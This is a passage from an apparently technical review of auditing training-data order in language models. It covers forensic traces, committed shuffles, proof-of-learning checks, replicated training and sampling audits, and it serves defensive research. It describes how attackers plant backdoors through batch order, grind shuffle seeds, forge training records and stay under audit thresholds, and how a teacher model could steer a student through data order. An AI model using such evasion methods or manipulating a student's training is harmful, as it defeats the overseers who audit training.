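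The fixed random order is a better stand-in for a hidden attack, and its successive gradients were only slightly more similar than those under fresh shuffling. The step sizes differed more clearly, but the fixed random and stride runs were also the two that learned the task, and Adam's relative steps grow as a network converges and its gradients shrink. The difference in step size may therefore reflect successful learning, with order only an indirect cause. LeDoux's smaller experiment, where fresh shuffling also worked, would be a good place to check this.

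All these values come from one seed per order, and LeDoux acknowledges that nobody has established false-positive rates. Those rates matter a great deal if attacks are rare. Suppose a monitor flags every attacked run and 1% of clean ones. If one run in 1,000 is attacked, about ten out of eleven alarms will be false. Shuffling once and reusing the order, which is common and usually harmless, might set off the same alarm.

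LeDoux also points out that even ordinary shuffling produces large order effects over short periods, so finding a deliberate pattern among them may require knowing which directions in parameter space to watch. An auditor would then need some idea of the behaviour the attacker wants.

### What do the finished weights reveal?

Sweeney's test of training order starts with two models that have trained on sources A and B in opposite orders. The tester subtracts one model's weights from the other's and multiplies the result by the bracket $b$, using the dot product. If the first model had A first, this gives about

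$$(\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA})\cdot b \approx \eta^2\|b\|^2$$

which is positive. If it had B first, the result is negative. After one SGD step on each source, the sign was right in 66 of 72 cases, or 92%, across four language models. It was right in all 36 cases on the two largest, with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

An auditor usually has only one model, but could calculate where the two updates would have taken it if they hadn't affected each other, then check which side of that point the model is on. Sweeney found that this worked 77.8% of the time on one of the four models and was no better than chance on the other three.

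The one-parameter example shows why. Starting from 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, the two updates would lead to 0.1 if they didn't interact. Training on A and then B ends at 0.1, while the reverse order ends at 0.09. Neither order ends above 0.1, so the sign of the difference from 0.1 doesn't distinguish them. Subtracting one result from the other removes the offset they share.

The trace also fades quickly. Sweeney trained pairs of 4-billion-parameter models for sixteen more updates on unrelated data. Afterward, only 13 of 20 pairs still had a trace in the right direction, and among the pairs that had started with one, its median strength was 7% of the original. Most training runs have thousands of updates, so the test isn't yet a practical forensic tool.

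*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a longer-lasting trace of training order. Language models tend to assign slightly higher probabilities to text they saw later in training. The researchers record the probability a model gives each passage in a sample of the training data, then correlate these probabilities with the passages' positions in the training order. If the order was random, any correlation in an unrelated model should be due to chance. The researchers can therefore calculate an exact p-value, the probability that an unrelated model would show a correlation at least as strong as the one observed.

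They wanted a developer to be able to prove that someone else's model derives from the developer's own. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and the p-value was at most $10^{-8}$ in all but six cases. In the three models with the weakest evidence, the fine-tuning that hid the trace had also made the models much worse at predicting ordinary text.

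The correlations are small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. To reach a p-value of $10^{-8}$, a correlation of 0.1 requires about 3,000 passages, 0.01 about 300,000, and 0.001 about 30 million. Some passages are easier to predict than others, and correcting for this by subtracting an unrelated reference model's probabilities reduced the text needed by roughly a factor of ten.

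This test can expose a false record of training. According to its documentation, Pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model that researchers often use to study training, was trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates. Kuditipudi and colleagues found strong evidence, with a p-value of $10^{-60}$, that it was actually trained on the ordinary version.

However, the test has two weaknesses as a check for tampering. A record that is 99% accurate would produce almost the same correlation as a fully accurate one, so the test wouldn't detect a few altered batches. The p-value is also exact only if the order was random, which is what an auditor would want to establish. If someone had put the easiest passages last, even an unrelated model would tend to give later passages higher probabilities.

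Kuditipudi and colleagues also found that order alone can detectably affect a model's writing. They used three copies of OLMo 2 7B that were trained on the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining, about 1% of the total, in different orders. They took 640 tokens generated by one copy and compared how likely each copy was to produce that text. The median p-value was 0.0014, although it varied widely because they had only two other copies for comparison. An auditor using this method would need to train such copies.

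### Committing to an order before training

Detection is much easier if the auditor knows what the order should have been. A developer can arrange this in six steps:

1. The developer fixes the dataset, batch size and shuffling code, and publishes a hash of them. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one character of the input changes.
2. The developer waits for a random number from a public source that nobody involved controls, such as a service that publishes new random numbers on a fixed schedule.
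3. The shuffling code combines that number with the hash to produce a seed, and the seed determines the order.
4. During training, the machines record a hash of each batch and save a checkpoint of the model at regular intervals.
5. An auditor compares the recorded batches with the order that the seed should have produced.
6. The auditor chooses some stretches of training at random, repeats them, and compares the results with the saved checkpoints.

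Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose most of this procedure. They mainly wanted to stop developers from lying about their data, and their seed is

$$s = H(h_1, h_2, \ldots, h_n, r)$$

where $H$ is the hash function, $h_1$ to $h_n$ are the hashes of the individual training examples, and $r$ is an extra number. Because the seed depends on every example, a developer who later claims to have used different data would also have to claim a completely different order, which the saved checkpoints wouldn't match.

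Fixing the order first also blocks the gradient-matching attack of 2021, because nobody knows the network's later parameters before training starts.

The weak point is $r$, a 32-bit number that the developer picks to run experiments with different seeds, which allows about 4.3 billion possible orders. Training on each would take far too much compute, but a dishonest developer can generate the shuffles without training and look for one with a useful pattern. If a large dataset is split evenly between two groups, the best of 4.3 billion shuffles would have about 80 members of the chosen group among its last 100 examples, or about 600 among its last 1,000. Ganesh and colleagues made small networks less fair with an order that ended in a three-to-one mix, so this kind of search could matter for a model that is very sensitive to its last few batches.

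Removing $r$ wouldn't solve the problem, because a developer could still get a new seed by adding a space to one document. A public random number prevents both tricks if it appears after the developer has published the hash. The developer should also have to report abandoned runs, because otherwise they could restart training with new random numbers until a favourable order came up.

The shuffle seed must be unpredictable to whoever supplies the data. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) found that Google's fine-tuning service for Gemini models applied the same shuffle to every dataset of a given size, so a customer could work out the order. Suppose a service always trains on the third example in the file first, then the first, the fourth and the second. A customer who wants the model to see W, X, Y and Z in that sequence can submit them as X, Z, W, Y. A fixed shuffle protects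 customers who accidentally upload a sorted file. Drawing a new seed after each upload also stops customers from choosing the order.

Where the machines record the batches also matters, and the safest place is just before the gradient calculation. If the data loader makes the record, an attacker who controls a later component can change the batches or their order without affecting the record. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) organizes the records as a hash tree, a structure in which a single hash commits the developer to all the batches. The auditor can choose later which batches to check, and the developer then has to disclose only the data needed for those checks.

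### How can an auditor tell whether the record is true?

Whoever controls the training machines can write the correct hashes in the record and train on something else. The auditor therefore has to check that the recorded batches produced the model. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) notes that practical systems for proving this cryptographically exist only for simple tasks, such as linear and logistic regression. Repeating the whole run would work in principle but, as *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) points out, would take as much computation as the original training.

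*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced a compromise in which an auditor repeats only selected parts of a training run. The developer keeps the data order, the settings and a series of checkpoints. The auditor starts from one checkpoint, trains on the recorded batches, and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint. The scheme was meant to help developers prove that they had trained a model themselves, so faking a record had to take at least as much computation as honest training.

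*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes how an attacker can forge a proof of having trained a stolen model. The attacker trains honestly for a short time, then constructs artificial data for one last update that leads to the stolen model's weights. The attacker has to choose that data after seeing the parameters, which committing to the data order before training rules out.

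Choi and colleagues add a test for forged checkpoints that takes much less computation. A model fits its most recent training data unusually well, so each checkpoint should have a lower loss on the batches just before it than on comparable unseen text. Using 1% of the data from each segment between checkpoints, they detected forged records that joined two training runs, invented intermediate checkpoints, or included data the model hadn't trained on. The test added about 1.3% to the computation used for the original training, not counting any repeated segments.

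An auditor can use this test to identify roughly which segment an example belongs to, but not where in the segment it came. In the main experiments with GPT-2, a segment was 1,000 updates, or about 490 million tokens. An attacker could sort all the examples within a segment without affecting the test much. The test also became weaker near the end of training, when the learning rate was low.

Retraining a segment should reveal changes inside it if they move the final weights far enough. When Choi and colleagues added GitHub text equal to 5% of one segment, retraining detected the addition but the memorization test missed it. They didn't try retraining a segment whose batches were genuine but in the wrong order. They warn that their methods can't yet detect small additions, including those that plant backdoors.

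### Why an honest run may not match

Two honest runs with the same data, order and seed can still produce different weights, because rounding errors depend on the sequence in which numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, each sum rounds to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Different types of GPU add numbers in different sequences, and *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that even GPUs of the same type can do so if they schedule the work differently.

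Chang and colleagues' repeated pretraining suggests that these differences can grow over a long run until even retraining with the original seed gives a noticeably different model, so an auditor who compared only the finished models would learn very little. Repeating a short segment from a saved checkpoint gives the differences less time to grow.

The simplest way to handle hardware noise is to accept small differences between the repeated and reported checkpoints. Choi and colleagues divide the distance between the two checkpoints by the distance the model moved during the segment, and flag the segment if the result is too large. But an attacker who makes only a few swaps might stay below the limit, because swapping two batches changes the weights very little when the learning rate is small.

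Exact reproduction would prevent an attacker from hiding a harmful order behind hardware variation. Developers can turn off the hardware features that cause the variation. LeDoux's code, for example, gives bit-for-bit identical results, but only on the same hardware and software. *Hawkeye* describes another method, rounding intermediate results so that small errors don't accumulate. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, the original trainer supplies extra information so that an auditor with a different GPU can remove the effects of the hardware.

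### How many segments should an auditor check?

If a fraction $f$ of the segments is bad and the auditor checks $m$ at random, the chance of finding at least one bad segment is about

$$1-(1-f)^m$$

The table assumes a run with 100,000 segments, and that repeating a bad segment always exposes it.

| Segments with tampering | Chance of catching it with 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
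|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 95% | About 300 |
| 100 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 5 | 1.5% | About 45,000 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 95,000 |

Checking 300 segments takes only 0.3% as much computation as the original training run and protects against an attacker who interferes throughout it. If the attacker changes only five segments, reaching the same level of confidence takes almost half the computation of the original run. If hardware noise means that repeating a tampered segment exposes the tampering only half the time, the 95% chance of detection in the first row falls to 78%.

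The 2021 backdoors used ten attack batches at the end of training, which could easily fit in a single segment, so random checks would be least useful against one of the attacks that most needs catching. An auditor should always repeat the last segments of each stage, since recent data tends to have more influence, and any segments where the weights moved unusually far. The auditor should choose the remaining checks at random, and only after the developer has submitted the record, so an attacker can't know which segments are safe to change.

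The auditor can compare the recorded hashes with the committed order for every batch, because this requires no retraining. The comparison would catch even one misplaced batch if the attacker controls only the storage or the data loader, since that attacker can't alter a record made later in the pipeline. The low detection rates in the table apply only to attackers who can also falsify the record.

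### Comparing several providers

A customer who rents computing power may not be able to repeat any of the training. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to have other providers repeat some of it. The customer divides training into short runs, sends a random selection of them to several providers, and measures how much the returned models differ. Honest providers should return similar models, while a provider that also trains a backdoor should return one that differs from the rest. When half the providers were malicious and each planted a different backdoor, the method identified 99.6% of them.

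The cost depends on how many of the short runs the customer repeats. Sending 5% of them to two additional providers adds 10% to the computing bill. The method works with as few as three providers, but it assumes that some are honest and that the malicious ones don't cooperate or use the same backdoor.

Jia and colleagues tested providers that altered the data or the training method, not ones that only changed the order. They listed data order as one reason honest providers' models differ, and kept the runs short to limit such differences. If each provider shuffles the data independently, a carefully reordered run could pass for normal variation. The customer should therefore specify the exact order. This won't help if the customer's own order is harmful, because every provider will follow it and return the same result.

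### Reducing the influence of order

A developer can also make training less sensitive to order, whether or not anyone has tampered with it.

| Measure | Cost | Attacks it leaves open | Effect on a planned curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh shuffling every epoch | Little computation, but random reads can be slow | A chosen seed or a compromised loader | Removes it, unless shuffling stays within each stage |
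| Larger batches | More memory and fewer updates per epoch | Batches sorted by source or class | Keeps the order of the stages |
| Averaging models trained in different orders | One run for each order | Interference with all the runs | None, if every run uses the same stages |
| Rehearsal at the end | Extra training on some examples | Damage the rehearsal data doesn't correct | Weakens the emphasis on the last stage |
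| Independent shuffling of data from another model | A delay while examples accumulate | Harmful selection or content | Stops the other model from adapting the order |

Fresh shuffling is the obvious default when training lasts several epochs, but single-pass pretraining gets only one shuffle.

Randomly drawn batches are more alike when they are larger, which weakens order effects. But developers often raise the learning rate to compensate for fewer updates, and that strengthens order effects again. In the 2021 backdoor experiments, larger batches weakened the white-box flag attack but not the black-box version.

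Averaging $k$ models reduces random variation between orders by a factor of about $\sqrt{k}$, but it only dilutes the effect of a malicious order. In the one-parameter example, a run with all of source B at the end finishes at 0.88, while random shuffles average 0.49. Averaging that run with nine random ones gives about 0.53. For large networks, the copies should start from the same partly trained model, since the average of two networks trained separately from scratch may not work at all. Repeating only the last stage also limits the extra computation. Two extra copies of the last 1% of pretraining, like the ones Kuditipudi and colleagues used, would add about 2%.

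Rehearsal means ending training with a random mixture of data from all the earlier sources. In the example, twenty more steps that alternate between A and B reduce the gap between the two block schedules from 0.77 to 0.09. The learning rate has to be high enough for these steps to have an effect. Lu and colleagues' test of order suggests that the mixture should contain safety text, because the model lost more refusals when web text came last. Souly and colleagues' results suggest that a mixture of ordinary instructions would remove a backdoor far more slowly than examples that directly contradict it. Whoever chooses the rehearsal data controls what the model trains on last, so the same safeguards have to apply to that data.

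When a teacher model supplies the training data and is rewarded for its student's results, LeDoux recommends that an independent process outside the teacher's control randomize the order. This is easy if the examples arrive in bulk. If they arrive in small groups, shuffling within each group still lets the teacher choose the order of the groups, so the developer has to collect a large number of examples before shuffling them. The teacher then can't respond quickly to the student's mistakes, though that ability may be the reason for using a teacher. Shuffling also doesn't stop a teacher from influencing the student through the content of the examples.

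### What happens to deliberate curricula?

A rule requiring random data order would prohibit most current language-model training, since developers deliberately put mathematics, code and instructions in later stages. It would also prohibit orders that have shown some benefit, such as saving high-quality text for the end while the learning rate is still high.

Developers can still use a curriculum if they commit to it in advance. They would publish the stages, each stage's mixture of sources and the learning-rate schedule, then use the public random number to shuffle the data within each stage. Choi and colleagues' method allows this kind of randomized curriculum. For data that arrives in instalments, they suggest a new seed for each instalment, provided it is large enough to stop anyone from trying every possible order.

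With some methods, a developer can't commit to an order beforehand. GraB sets each epoch's order from the gradients of the previous one, so an auditor would have to repeat those calculations as well as the training. In reinforcement learning, a developer can commit to the order of the prompts but not to the model's replies, and Choi and colleagues say their protocol doesn't apply there.

A commitment also doesn't make a curriculum safe. An auditor can confirm that safety data came before a long stretch of web text, as the developer announced, but the model may still lose more of its refusal behaviour than it would have in the opposite order. Detecting this requires training models with the stages in different orders and comparing their behaviour after post-training. For a large model, developers would probably have to run the comparison on smaller ones and hope the result carries over.
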